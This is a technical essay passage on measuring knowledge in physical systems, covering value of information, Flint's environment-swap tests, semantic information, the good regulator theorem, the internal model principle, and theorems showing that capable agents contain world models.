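Each simple sense helps with only one of the two goals. An animal that can make both distinctions does best, and its signals also show whether the salt level is 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8. It has gained a fairly accurate measure of salt just by serving two goals. But neither goal depends on properties such as the water's colour, so nothing here would lead the animal to perceive them.

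## Measuring how far action depends on knowledge

At the two pools, being able to tell middling salt levels from extreme ones raised the thirsty animal's average from 2.5 to 3, a gain of 0.5. Decision theorists call this kind of gain the *value of information*.

### What a test is worth to a smith

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a medieval smith in a reply to Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021). The smith would like to treat iron differently depending on its composition. Suppose two kinds of iron are equally common and look alike. The right treatment for a piece has a value of 10, the wrong one has a value of 0, and a cautious treatment has a value of 6 with either kind.

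Let u(a, w) be the payoff of action a when the world is in state w, and let p(s) be the probability that a test gives the result s. The value of the test is

Σ p(s) max_a E[u(a, w) | s] − max_a E[u(a, w)].

The sum is the average payoff of an agent who sees each result and then chooses the best action. The last term is the average payoff of the best single action without the test. For the smith, the last term is 6, because guessing the kind of iron has an average payoff of only 5.

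| Accuracy of the test | Information about the iron | Average payoff with the test | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 8 | 2 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 6 | 0 |

If the smith followed the 55 per cent test, he would average 5.5, so he does better to ignore it and use the cautious treatment. The test carries some information, but not enough to change what he should do. A single test is useful to him only if it is more than 60 per cent accurate.

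Several tests can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose the smith has several tests that are each right 55 per cent of the time and make independent errors. If two agree, they are right 59.9 per cent of the time, which is just too low for him to act on. If three agree, they are right 64.6 per cent of the time, so he should follow them. Three tests agree on about a quarter of the pieces, which makes them worth about 0.12 per piece together. We therefore can't measure the value of somebody's knowledge by adding up the values of separate facts.

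The value also depends on the smith's other options. If the cautious treatment yielded only 5, the 55 per cent test would be worth 0.5. If it yielded 9, even the 80 per cent test would be worth nothing.

Wentworth describes the smith without mentioning beliefs. In this description, the smith chooses an action for every possible state of the world at once. Without information, he has to choose the same action for both kinds of iron. If somebody hands him a piece of paper with one symbol for the first kind of iron and another for the second, he can choose a different action for each. Information removes a constraint on his choices, and its value is how much better he can do without it.

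This suits Flint's purpose quite well, because a tester can check whether a physical thing lets a system act differently in different circumstances. But the tester still needs to know the payoffs. A tester can easily say what a smith wants, but will find it much harder to say what an unfamiliar machine in a shipping container wants, or whether it wants anything.

### Moving an agent without warning

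Flint's own proposal starts with the example of a computer that has to send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to transmit once. It scans the sky for radio signals and combines many noisy observations into an estimate of the satellite's position.

At first, the computer has about the same chance of eventually reaching the satellite wherever the satellite is. As it settles on one position, it becomes more likely to succeed if the satellite is there and less likely if it is anywhere else. Just before it transmits, its success depends almost completely on whether the satellite is at that position. Flint found this surprising, because we usually think that knowledge makes people more flexible.

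Flint's second example is a young adult from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. They can now find food, housing and health care more easily, but would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers. A search engine can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right, so if we count every possible arrangement of the world equally, learning to use one leaves them worse off in a great many cases. The knowledge helps because the actual world is one of the few where the answers are mostly correct.

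A system can lack knowledge of its surroundings even when its expected performance is sensitive to them. An antenna that has rusted in place can reach a satellite in only one position, so its performance depends heavily on where the satellite is, but we wouldn't say the antenna knows where the satellite is. Flint briefly considered defining knowledge as this sensitivity, but that definition would be too broad.

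A better version of the proposal compares two histories. We let an agent run in one environment, suddenly move it to another, and measure how much worse it does than if it had been there from the start. Let P(a, b) be its performance in environment b after a period of preparation in environment a. For an agent that has prepared in e₀, Flint's measure is then

K(e₀) = the average, over other environments e, of P(e, e) − P(e₀, e).

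Suppose the satellite could be in any of ten positions, and the computer finds the right one 90 per cent of the time. If we move the satellite just before the transmission, the computer will succeed only if it had mistakenly chosen the new position. If its mistakes are spread evenly, this happens in one case in 90, so K is 0.90 − 0.01, or about 0.89. If we move the satellite before the first observation, K is 0, because the computer has not yet learned anything about the old position. K is also 0 for the rusted antenna, which would have done just as badly if the satellite had been in its new position all along.

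Flint also applied the test to three driverless go-karts. The first uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and plans its turn. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to get round a bend it has seen coming, but 14 seconds if we replace a right-hand bend with a left-hand one just as it enters. Its K is the difference, 4 seconds. The second drives straight ahead until it hits a wall, corrects its direction slightly and carries on. If it takes 20 seconds for every bend, the switch makes no difference and its K is 0. The third drives like the second but records everything its sensors detect. Its K is also 0, although its recordings have more mutual information with the track than anything in the first kart.

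So the test settles the case of the recorder, which measures of information alone could not do. A low K isn't an advantage, however, since the kart with the camera is 6 seconds faster than the other two even after the switch.

### Bent wheels and quick learners

K can be high for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as damage. A kart that has worn out its tyres on a rough track will do worse on a smooth track than a kart that has been there all along. We can correct for this by also moving a kart from the smooth track to the rough one. With its fresh tyres, it will do better there than a kart that has already worn out its tyres on the rough track. If the damage adds the same time on both tracks, the two differences cancel out.

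A fixed habit is harder to deal with. Suppose a kart drives round an oval track that always turns left, scraping the wall until its front wheels are bent to the left. It now goes round faster than when it was new. If another kart's wheels are bent to the right on an oval that turns right, each kart will do better than the other on its own track. K is positive in both directions, but neither kart has a map of either track. Similarly, a climber who has spent a month high in the mountains has more red blood cells than someone who has just arrived from the coast, and will climb better there without necessarily knowing more about the mountains.

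Flint could accept these results and say that K measures how closely a system has become fitted to its environment, by whatever means. But then we could not infer from a high K whether the system has learned something it could use in another way. The kart with a camera might use its estimate of a bend to decide when to brake as well as how far to turn, whereas bent wheels can only make a kart turn left. We would need to open the kart up or give it a different task to find out which sort it is.

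The test can also miss knowledge. A kart might have a detailed map of its track but replace it within a hundredth of a second of seeing a new track. Its K would be close to 0, because K measures how much worse the kart does with the wrong model, not how much the model contains. Flint points out that the trick still works on a kart designed for tracks that change shape, as long as the kart takes time to build its model. But for a very quick learner, we would have to make the switch so late that it has no time to look again, as we did with the satellite.

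This method also has trouble detecting knowledge that is useful everywhere. If we move a chemist from one laboratory to another, she will probably work about as well as before, because the same reactions happen in both. To detect her knowledge of chemistry, we would need a world with different chemistry. Inborn knowledge is hard to detect for a similar reason. A frog that we move from a pond to a tank of flying pellets will snap at the pellets, but so will a frog that hatched in the tank, unless it learns not to. We would have to compare the pond frog with frogs whose ancestors had evolved in such tanks.

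*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments that disturb a system and measure its response. A system that corrects errors well may show no response to a narrow range of disturbances, and a dormant one may not respond at all. A negative result therefore applies only to the disturbances tested and the period observed.

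### What a system needs to know to persist

K, like the value of information, requires a measure of how well a system is doing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, chose the system's ability to go on existing because they wanted a measure that would apply to any physical system, without a scientist assigning it a goal or studying its evolutionary history. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to maintain itself.

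Their method begins with a large collection of systems, each in its own environment. An experimenter decides where the system ends and its environment begins, and how long to wait. The experimenter then scrambles the correlations between the systems and their environments, for instance by moving each system into an environment that belonged to another, and compares how well the two collections survive:

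ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

V is the *viability* of the systems at the end of the period, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert set equal to minus the entropy of the system's state. Far fewer arrangements of a bird's atoms make a living bird than make a heap of dust, so a collection of birds that stay alive has a lower entropy than one in which many die and decay.

If we swap rocks between fields, they will crumble no faster over the next year, so ΔV is close to 0. ΔV is also close to 0 for hurricanes if we move them to other places with warm sea and cool air and measure the effect after an hour. But some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If we move these birds to other forests, more of them will starve within the year, so the information in their memories has a high value.

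This gives sensible results for several of Flint's cases. Swapping the metal casings of a thousand shipping-container computers would not make any of the casings less durable, so the marks that light has left on them are not semantic information for the casings. The rock in orbit has no semantic information either. A ship with its crew and chart does have some, because more ships would sink if every crew had the chart of another coast.

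Complete scrambling shows whether a system needs any of its information, but not which part it needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble the information partially, by merging some states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of information that preserves the system's full viability. If an animal has one bit of information about which of two places has food, and 1,000 bits about things that never affect its survival, only the one bit is semantic.

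They worked this out for a simulated agent in a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is. This is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and these have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The entropy of this choice is

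2 × (1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) = 1.37 bits.

So about 59 per cent of the agent's information helps to keep it alive.

### Losing information and having it scrambled

Scrambling information can do more harm than removing it. If the smith loses his perfect test, he goes back to the cautious treatment and his average payoff falls from 10 to 6. If somebody secretly replaces the test with a coin toss, he keeps trusting it and his payoff falls to 5. The information is therefore worth 4, but scrambling it lowers his payoff by 5. With the 80 per cent test, the figures are 2 and 3. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure something like the loss from scrambling, because the birds in the wrong forest keep searching where they remember hiding food. This loss is a good measure of how much a system relies on its information, but it can overstate how much worse off the system would be if it had never had that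 information.

A system can also use accurate information badly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine mutant bacteria that sense the direction of food and swim away from it. Here ΔV is negative, because scrambling the information would help the bacteria survive. But the amount of semantic information is never negative, since it includes information that affects survival for better or worse. This seems right, because the mutants detect food as accurately as normal bacteria and differ only in how they respond.

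The choice of survival as the measure is more questionable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that a scientist still has to choose the viability function, although they argue that almost any goal requires a system to survive for some time. Low entropy also has problems as a measure, since a rhinoceros and a human being both have low entropy, and the measure would not register one turning into the other. Much knowledge also makes no difference to survival. An astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy is unlikely to affect whether she lives through the year, so on this definition it would be meaningless to her. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, proposes a more general measure that gives survival no special role.

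Whether information counts as semantic also depends on the period over which we measure survival, as *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) emphasises. A bird that has just eaten will survive the next hour wherever its food is, so the food's location is not semantic information over an hour, although it is over a year.

### How accurate a forager has to be

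Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated animal looking for food. The animal moves at a constant speed, using up its energy as it goes, and travels in a straight line when it has no target. When it detects food within 4 units, it turns towards it, and it collects any food that comes within 1 unit. They measured viability by the animal's average lifespan.

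They then made its sense of direction less accurate. With noise η, its heading was equally likely to be wrong by any angle up to 180η degrees on either side. Each time it detected food, it gained log₂(1/η) bits of information, which falls to 0 when η is 1 and the heading is completely random. They tried 200 levels of noise and ran 10,000 simulations at each.

Small amounts of noise made almost no difference to how long the animal lived, but beyond a certain level its average lifetime fell sharply. This level follows from the geometry. If the animal heads for food 4 units away and can reach 1 unit to either side of its path, it will always collect the food as long as its heading is off by no more than 14.5 degrees, the angle whose sine is 1/4. With larger errors it will sometimes miss. The critical level of noise is therefore 14.5/180, or about 0.08, which corresponds to about 3.6 bits each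 time the animal detects food.

A perfect sense of direction would provide infinitely many bits, since specifying an angle exactly takes infinitely many digits. The animal needs fewer than four bits, and more accuracy than that shortens its journeys only slightly. The threshold did not depend on the animal's speed, and it stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues had the animal wander at random or in bursts while it had no target.

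Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, studied a more lifelike model of a bacterium. It moves on a grid of 100 cells and counts up to nine nutrients in its immediate surroundings. If the count is above zero and has not fallen since the last step, it keeps going in the same direction. Otherwise, it moves at random. A bacterium that finds no food starves after 20 steps.

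Brand and colleagues limited how high the bacterium could count and ran 20,000 simulations. When food was scarce, a bacterium that could count only to three survived nearly as often as one that could count to nine, with a loss of no more than 10 per cent. When food was more plentiful, it had to count to four, because with a lower limit the count was often at its maximum and the bacterium couldn't tell whether it was getting closer to the source.

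These amounts of information are enough, but smaller amounts might be too. Brand and colleagues restricted the bacterium's senses mainly by lowering the limit on its count. Merging counts in another way, such as treating one and two as the same, might preserve its chances with even less information. Both studies are simulations whose designers knew exactly what the senses measured. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of research on information in living systems, describes a proposed experiment on semantic information in a flow reactor.

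### When losing the map shrinks the range of starts

Another way to avoid assigning a goal is to observe where a system tends to end up. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as a closed physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, despite disturbances. Mathematicians call the range of starting states a *basin of attraction*. The system includes both what changes and what changes it, such as the unfinished house, the builders and their tools. We can apply the definition without first identifying an agent inside the system.

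A comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* uses this idea to say when somebody is using a map. Suppose a helmsman wants to reach a village by nightfall. He is *conditioning on* the chart if changing the chart would change how he steers. He is using the chart's knowledge of the coast if, in addition:

- the ship would reach the village from fewer starting states if he did not steer by the chart;
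- when he has the chart, being able to see the coast as well would add few starting states;
- when he does not have the chart, being able to see the coast would add many.

The first of these conditions shows that the chart helps, and the other two show that it helps because of the information it contains about the coast. Comparing the chart with a barometer, which a helmsman can use to decide when to shelter before a storm, shows why those two are necessary. We could try 100 combinations of starting point and weather and count how many times the ship arrives.

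| | Neither object nor a view | Object only | View of the coast only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 30 | 80 | 85 | 87 |
| Barometer | 30 | 40 | 85 | 95 |

The chart and the barometer both change how the helmsman steers, and the ship arrives less often without them. A view of the coast adds 55 successful starts when he has neither object, but only 7 when he has the chart, because he has already learned from the chart most of what he would learn by looking. The view still adds 55 when he has the barometer, so the barometer is not a substitute for seeing the coast.

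This lets the tester find out what a vehicle is about. But the tester must already have some idea of what to try, because the method compares the chart with one candidate at a time. The method also cannot distinguish features that always occur together, which was the difficulty with the frog. For example, if gulls hover over every sandbank, the chart would also pass the test for knowledge of gulls.

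The result also depends on how we count starting states. The ship could start from infinitely many points, and if we count mostly those in open water, where nobody needs a chart, the chart will look almost useless. We also have to decide what it means to steer without the chart. A helmsman who knows he has no chart will be careful, but one who has a chart of some other coast may trust it and hit rocks. The same problem arose with the smith, and it would be sensible to report results for both cases.

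The proposal handles stored data well. If the ship carried 10,000 hours of video of the coast, the helmsman could in principle work out from it where the sandbanks are. But the video could not affect his steering until he had finished watching it. It would add few successful starts on a short voyage, but might add as many as the chart if he had months to prepare.

### The chart lost at sea

None of these measures detects knowledge in the chart that sinks before anyone uses it. If nobody steers by the chart, moving the ship to another coast does not change what the crew do with it. Scrambling its marks does not change who survives, and losing it does not reduce the number of places from which the ship can reach port. Yet Flint thought it would be strange to board the ship, watch the crew draw an accurate chart and then deny that knowledge was accumulating.

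Flint described a ship sailing into a storm that will certainly destroy it. The ship's chart has no future use, but it still seems to Flint to contain knowledge. This was a reply to the objection that the crew could have used the chart. The point matters in practice because the robot vacuum's owners would want to know what it has learned about them before it acts on it.

We can still say that the chart has a *capacity* to guide. A glass is fragile even if it is packed in foam and never dropped, and a chart can be capable of guiding a ship even if a storm is about to destroy it. The comment about the helmsman ends with a similar, unfinished suggestion that a chart contains knowledge accessible to a helmsman if we could get him to use it without changing him or the chart very much, for example by bringing it on board. As noted in the comment, this fails for a helmsman on the other side of the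 world who has no reason to visit this coast, because we would have to change his goal as well as the chart's location.

Another comment on Flint's post argues that if the lost chart counts as knowledge because we could have boarded the ship and read it, then the go-kart's recordings should count too, because we could take out the hard drive and read them. The two cases differ in how much computation a reader would need, so the capacity view, like usable information, seems to make knowledge a matter of degree.

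Charlie Steiner, another reader, thought the judgement about the chart comes from our own expectations. We know that people read charts, so we count a chart as knowledge before we have seen anyone use it. On this view, the judgement depends on whether the chart is legible to likely readers. Steiner concluded that we could not reproduce our judgements from the positions of the chart's atoms without also modelling who might come across it.

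Legibility explains why the chart seems so different from the rock, but it makes knowledge depend oddly on the surroundings. If everyone on land who could read charts died while the ship was at sea, the chart would have fewer likely readers, though nothing on board had changed. The capacity view avoids this because it depends on what would happen if a suitable reader had the chart, not on how likely that is. But it has to specify which readers are suitable, and Steiner's likely readers are a natural choice.

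The philosopher Karl Popper thought that knowledge did not need a knower. In "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", a 1967 lecture reprinted in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he put theories, problems and arguments in a third category, separate from physical objects and states of mind. A book is a physical object, but its contents belong to the third category. One of his examples was a set of logarithm tables that a computer has calculated and printed. Popper held that the numbers are knowledge even if nobody ever looks at most of them.

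Popper would therefore count the lost chart as knowledge without having to count the rock, because he required that somebody could in principle understand a book's contents, even if nobody ever does. This brings him closer to the capacity view than his slogan suggests. But his notion of knowledge is much wider than the one Flint was looking for. Popper thought that all our theories are guesses, and he included false theories in his third category along with true ones. A forger's imaginary chart would belong there too. So he can explain how an unread chart has content that people could discuss and criticise, but this does not show that the chart is a good guide to the coast.

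The capacity view has the advantage of being testable. Before the storm, somebody could copy the chart, give it to another crew with a reason to sail along this coast, and count how many more starting points they can reach port from with it than without it. The experiment works even if nobody on the doomed ship uses the chart. The same test would be harder with the robot vacuum, because we would first have to find out which part of the machine to copy and what could read it.

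## Whether good control requires a model of the world

Resemblance and success in action, two seemingly rival accounts of knowledge, would agree on many cases if a system could control its surroundings well only by having an internal copy of their structure. Any ship that regularly reached port in all weathers would then have to carry something like a chart. Several researchers have tried to prove claims of this kind, and what they have established depends on what they mean by "good control" and "model".

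### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that control requires making a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a brain that keeps its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of their paper and notes that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

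In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in state s with a fixed probability p(s). A regulator makes a response r with a probability that may depend on s, and the state and response together determine an outcome z. They define regulation as successful when it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible, which means keeping the outcome as constant as possible. For example, a current may push a ship left, right or not at all. A helmsman who always steers against it by the right amount keeps the ship on one line, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.

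The proof is short.

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response to a state and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. We could change the regulator so that it makes one of these responses slightly more often and the other slightly less often. We choose the direction that makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal.
3. This always lowers the entropy. If there are only two outcomes, for instance, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97 bits, while 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.88.
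4. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so the supposition was false. All the responses that an optimal regulator makes to a given state lead to the same outcome.
5. We can therefore keep one response to each state and drop the others without changing any outcome. The regulator now follows a fixed rule, r = h(s).

Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator and count it as a model because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping h". They admit that other regulators can do equally well. A heating system that tosses a coin to choose between two identical boilers keeps a house as warm as one that always uses the same boiler, but the state of the house doesn't determine which boiler it uses.

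So the theorem shows only that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, which is much less than its slogan suggests. If the same response is best in every state, a regulator that ignores the system counts as a model of it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the state. A device that just passed on what it received would count as a model too, even though it would not have to work anything out.

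Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clean them may succeed only on some days, while one that does nothing gets filthy streets every day and therefore lower entropy. Another reader replied that "good" here just means good at keeping things regular. Wentworth thought usefulness could be built into the outcome by adding more random coin tosses to less useful results, but he agreed that the original proof doesn't cover this.

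### Memory and many possible tasks

Wentworth first repaired the theorem for regulators that have to infer the state from incomplete data. In this version, the simplest regulator with the best expected payoff behaves as if it worked out the probability of each state and used only those probabilities to choose its response. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this version to noisy outcomes. But many internal mechanisms could make a regulator behave as if it had worked out these probabilities.

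Wentworth's main revision therefore requires the regulator to remember something. The regulator receives information in two rounds. After the first, it stores a summary M and loses access to the original data. The second round determines which task it faces, and it must respond using only M and the new information.

Suppose a pilot takes soundings in the morning and concludes that there is a sandbank in the eastern channel with probability q. If the only task is to decide whether the channel is more likely to be blocked than clear, the pilot needs to remember just one bit. But suppose orders arrive in the afternoon for ships with different cargoes and deadlines, so that one should go through if q is below 0.1, another if q is below 0.63, and so on for every possible threshold. Then the pilot has to remember q exactly, because a pilot who could not remember whether q was 0.62 or 0.64 would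 sometimes make the wrong decision about the second ship.

Now suppose also that the pilot remembers no more than these decisions require. Two mornings with the same q call for the same decision on every ship, so the pilot's memory must be the same after both, whereas different values of q call for different decisions on at least one ship and so must leave different memories. Wentworth's theorem generalises this. If a regulator is optimal, stores as little as possible and faces varied enough tasks, its memory corresponds one to one with the probabilities it should assign to the states of the system, given the first round of data.

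This is much closer to an internal model, because the regulator stores the summary and its performance depends on it. But the result depends on each assumption. Without the limit on memory, for example, the recorder from Flint's cases could keep all its raw data and work out an answer when a task arrived. The theorem also allows M to be in any code, however scrambled, so it does not show that relations among the parts of M match relations in the world. Wentworth said in the comments that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment, and not just its "black-box functionality".

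### A heater that copies its disturbance

In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more specific result, the *internal model principle*, for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. Suppose a disturbance follows a known kind of law, such as staying constant or oscillating with a fixed period. A feedback controller that eventually removes the disturbance's effect completely, and still does so if the properties of the controlled system change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

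Suppose a room loses heat at a constant 2 kilowatts, and a simple controller supplies heat in proportion to how far the room is below its target temperature. If the controller supplies 1 kilowatt per degree, the room settles 2 degrees below the target, where the heating balances the loss. With 4 kilowatts per degree, it settles half a degree below. No setting removes the error completely, because this controller supplies no heat when the room is at the target.

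We can solve this by adding a memory m, so that

heating = ke + m,

where m rises by ce every minute. If we choose the constants k and c sensibly, the room settles at the target. The memory stops changing only when the error is 0, and by then it equals 2 kilowatts. At that point the memory and the heat loss follow the same law, which is that the next value equals the present one. If the loss instead rose and fell every 24 hours, the memory would have to do the same without any error to drive it, so the controller would need an internal oscillator with the right period.

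A controller that could detect the cause of the disturbance might manage without this memory. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. Its nervous system detects the cold at the skin, and its body starts to produce more heat before its blood cools. But a heater that relied only on an outdoor thermometer would leave a permanent error if its makers had slightly misjudged the insulation of the house. The internal model principle excludes such heaters by requiring the controller to work even when the system changes slightly.

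The heater's memory matches something in the world, and the heater relies on the match. But the principle requires it to copy only the law of the disturbance, not where the walls are or why heat escapes. When the disturbance is constant, that law is just that the value doesn't change, and a screw that stays where somebody left it follows the same law. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that don't use one. That seems right for a constant disturbance but less convincing for the daily cycle, since few mechanisms happen to have a period of 24 hours.

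### A governor, some robots and a table

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder made James Watt's steam-engine governor the standard example of control without representation. The engine turns the governor's spindle, which has two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary device that would measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a new setting for the valve, steps that no part of Watt's governor carries out.

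He also denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, because angle and speed continuously affect each other. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve responds to the angle by letting in a suitable amount of steam. This is much the same dispute as the one about thermostats. Whoever is right, the governor is not a world model, because nobody could use it to work out what the engine would do under new conditions.

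We should also ask how well the governor controls the engine. At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g/(Lω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is 45 degrees at about 50 turns a minute and 30 degrees at about 45. Suppose a light load needs the valve opening that goes with 45 degrees, and a heavy load needs the wider opening that goes with 30. The engine must then run more slowly under the heavy load. The governor reduces the effect of the load without removing it, just like the heater with no memory. It therefore refutes the slogan that every good controller contains a model, but it is no exception to the internal model principle, which applies only to controllers that remove the error completely.

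Rodney Brooks built robots on a similar idea. His 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" argued that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the view that all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action, without learning explicit representations. One of Brooks's robots had a layer of control that turned it away from obstacles, another that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places. Such a robot needs no map to avoid a chair, because it can detect the chair when it gets close.

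This is consistent with Wentworth's theorem, in which the regulator has to act on data that is no longer available to it. A robot that has to fetch a cup from a room it left an hour ago can't find the way from its current sensor readings alone, although it could search. The disagreement is about how much intelligent behaviour can be guided by current readings, as avoiding chairs can, and how much needs stored information, as going straight to the cup does.

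A lookup table is a different sort of counterexample, because it can contain much information about places out of sight. If a building has 20 rooms, a table of 400 entries can give the best first step from every room to every other. A robot with this table can find its way as well as one with a map. It can also visit ten rooms in a given order by looking up each in turn. But if somebody locks a door, we have to correct every entry whose route went through it, whereas with a map we would delete one connection and let the robot plan new routes.

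The table doesn't help if the robot has to choose whichever of two long tasks is more likely to succeed. The table would need an entry for each pair of tasks, and there are about ten trillion ordered lists of ten rooms. Theorems about general agents rely on choices of this kind.

### Agents that cope with interference

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep choosing well when their environment changes. The environment is a set of variables connected by cause and effect. An agent observes some of them and makes a decision, and its reward depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Somebody can intervene on any variable, for instance by fixing its value, or can choose at random between several interventions. The agent knows what has been done, including the odds of any random choice, but cannot practise in the changed environment.

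An agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible one. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has no regret after any such interference, we can work out from its decisions how all the variables that influence the payoff affect one another, and with what probabilities.

The box with two lamps illustrates this. Observation alone could not show whether lamp X caused the state of lamp Y or the reverse. Suppose an agent that cannot see the lamps bets on whether Y is on, and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. We tell it that with probability q we have switched X on from outside, and that otherwise we have switched Y off. Let p be the probability that Y is on when we force X on. Then Y is on with probability qp, and the agent should bet that Y is on only if qp is more than 1/2.

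We repeat the offer with larger and larger values of q and record the value q* at which the agent changes its bet. It follows that

p = 1/(2q*).

If X causes Y, then p is 0.9 and the agent changes its bet at about q = 0.56. If Y causes X, then p is 0.5, and the agent has no reason to change its bet at any q below 1. So we can discover which variable causes the other from bets about Y alone.

An imperfect agent gives us a less exact estimate of p. The expected payoffs of the two bets differ by |2qp − 1|, so an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.53 and q = 0.58. Our estimate of p would lie between 0.86 and 0.95. Richens and Everitt proved that when regret is small, the largest possible error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. We may also miss some weak causal links.

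Their proof covers only decisions, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, that do not affect the variables that determine the payoff. This excludes robots and most other controllers, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to them. The proof also excludes tasks in which one policy is best in every environment, and some finely balanced environments where a variable affects the spread of the payoffs but not their average. An agent that needs practice after each change doesn't meet the conditions either. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment must make good decisions at once, without trying things at random.

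The main difficulty is that the theorem assumes so much. An agent that chooses well after every possible interference can already answer a great many causal questions, so its having causal knowledge is not very surprising. It is more surprising that a single kind of decision reveals relations among variables the agent may never observe. No real doctor copes with every possible change, and Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer would have a less complete causal model.

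### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see the current state, and that every state is reachable from every other. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

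The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the next moment. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps that the agent must complete in order. A goal can also offer a choice between two sequences of steps. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if its chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.5, this agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

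To recover the model, we offer the agent choices that depend on one unknown probability. Suppose a robot opens a sticking door with probability p each time it pushes, and we want to know p. We give it two ways to succeed:

- press a green button, then push the door ten times and open it at most k times;
- press a red button, then push the door ten times and open it more than k times.

After each push, the robot has to return to the closed door. It can't control how often the door opens, so its only important decision is which button to press. We ask again with larger values of k until the robot switches from red to green. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. The best choice therefore changes at k = 3, and we estimate p as 3/10.

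If the robot has a failure rate of 0.5, it may change at any k from 2 to 4, so our estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Longer tasks give better estimates. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, because each push requires two steps and the first button adds one more. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.2. With 1,000 pushes, the depth is 2,001 and the error is at most about 0.02. So even an agent with a high failure rate must encode the probabilities precisely if that rate doesn't rise on very long tasks.

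The estimate can still miss rare events. Suppose the door falls off its hinges once in 1,000 pushes, and we ask about 100 pushes. The chance that it never falls off is about 0.90, so even a perfect robot will choose "at most 0 times" as soon as we offer it, and we would estimate the probability as 0. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned about a rare accident, however serious.

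Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. But the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

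The theorem does not apply to *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Richens and colleagues proved separately that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the size of the probabilities. If a hard push is always more likely to open the door than a gentle one, a myopic agent should push hard whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it does not cover worlds where some changes are irreversible, such as a ship sinking for good.

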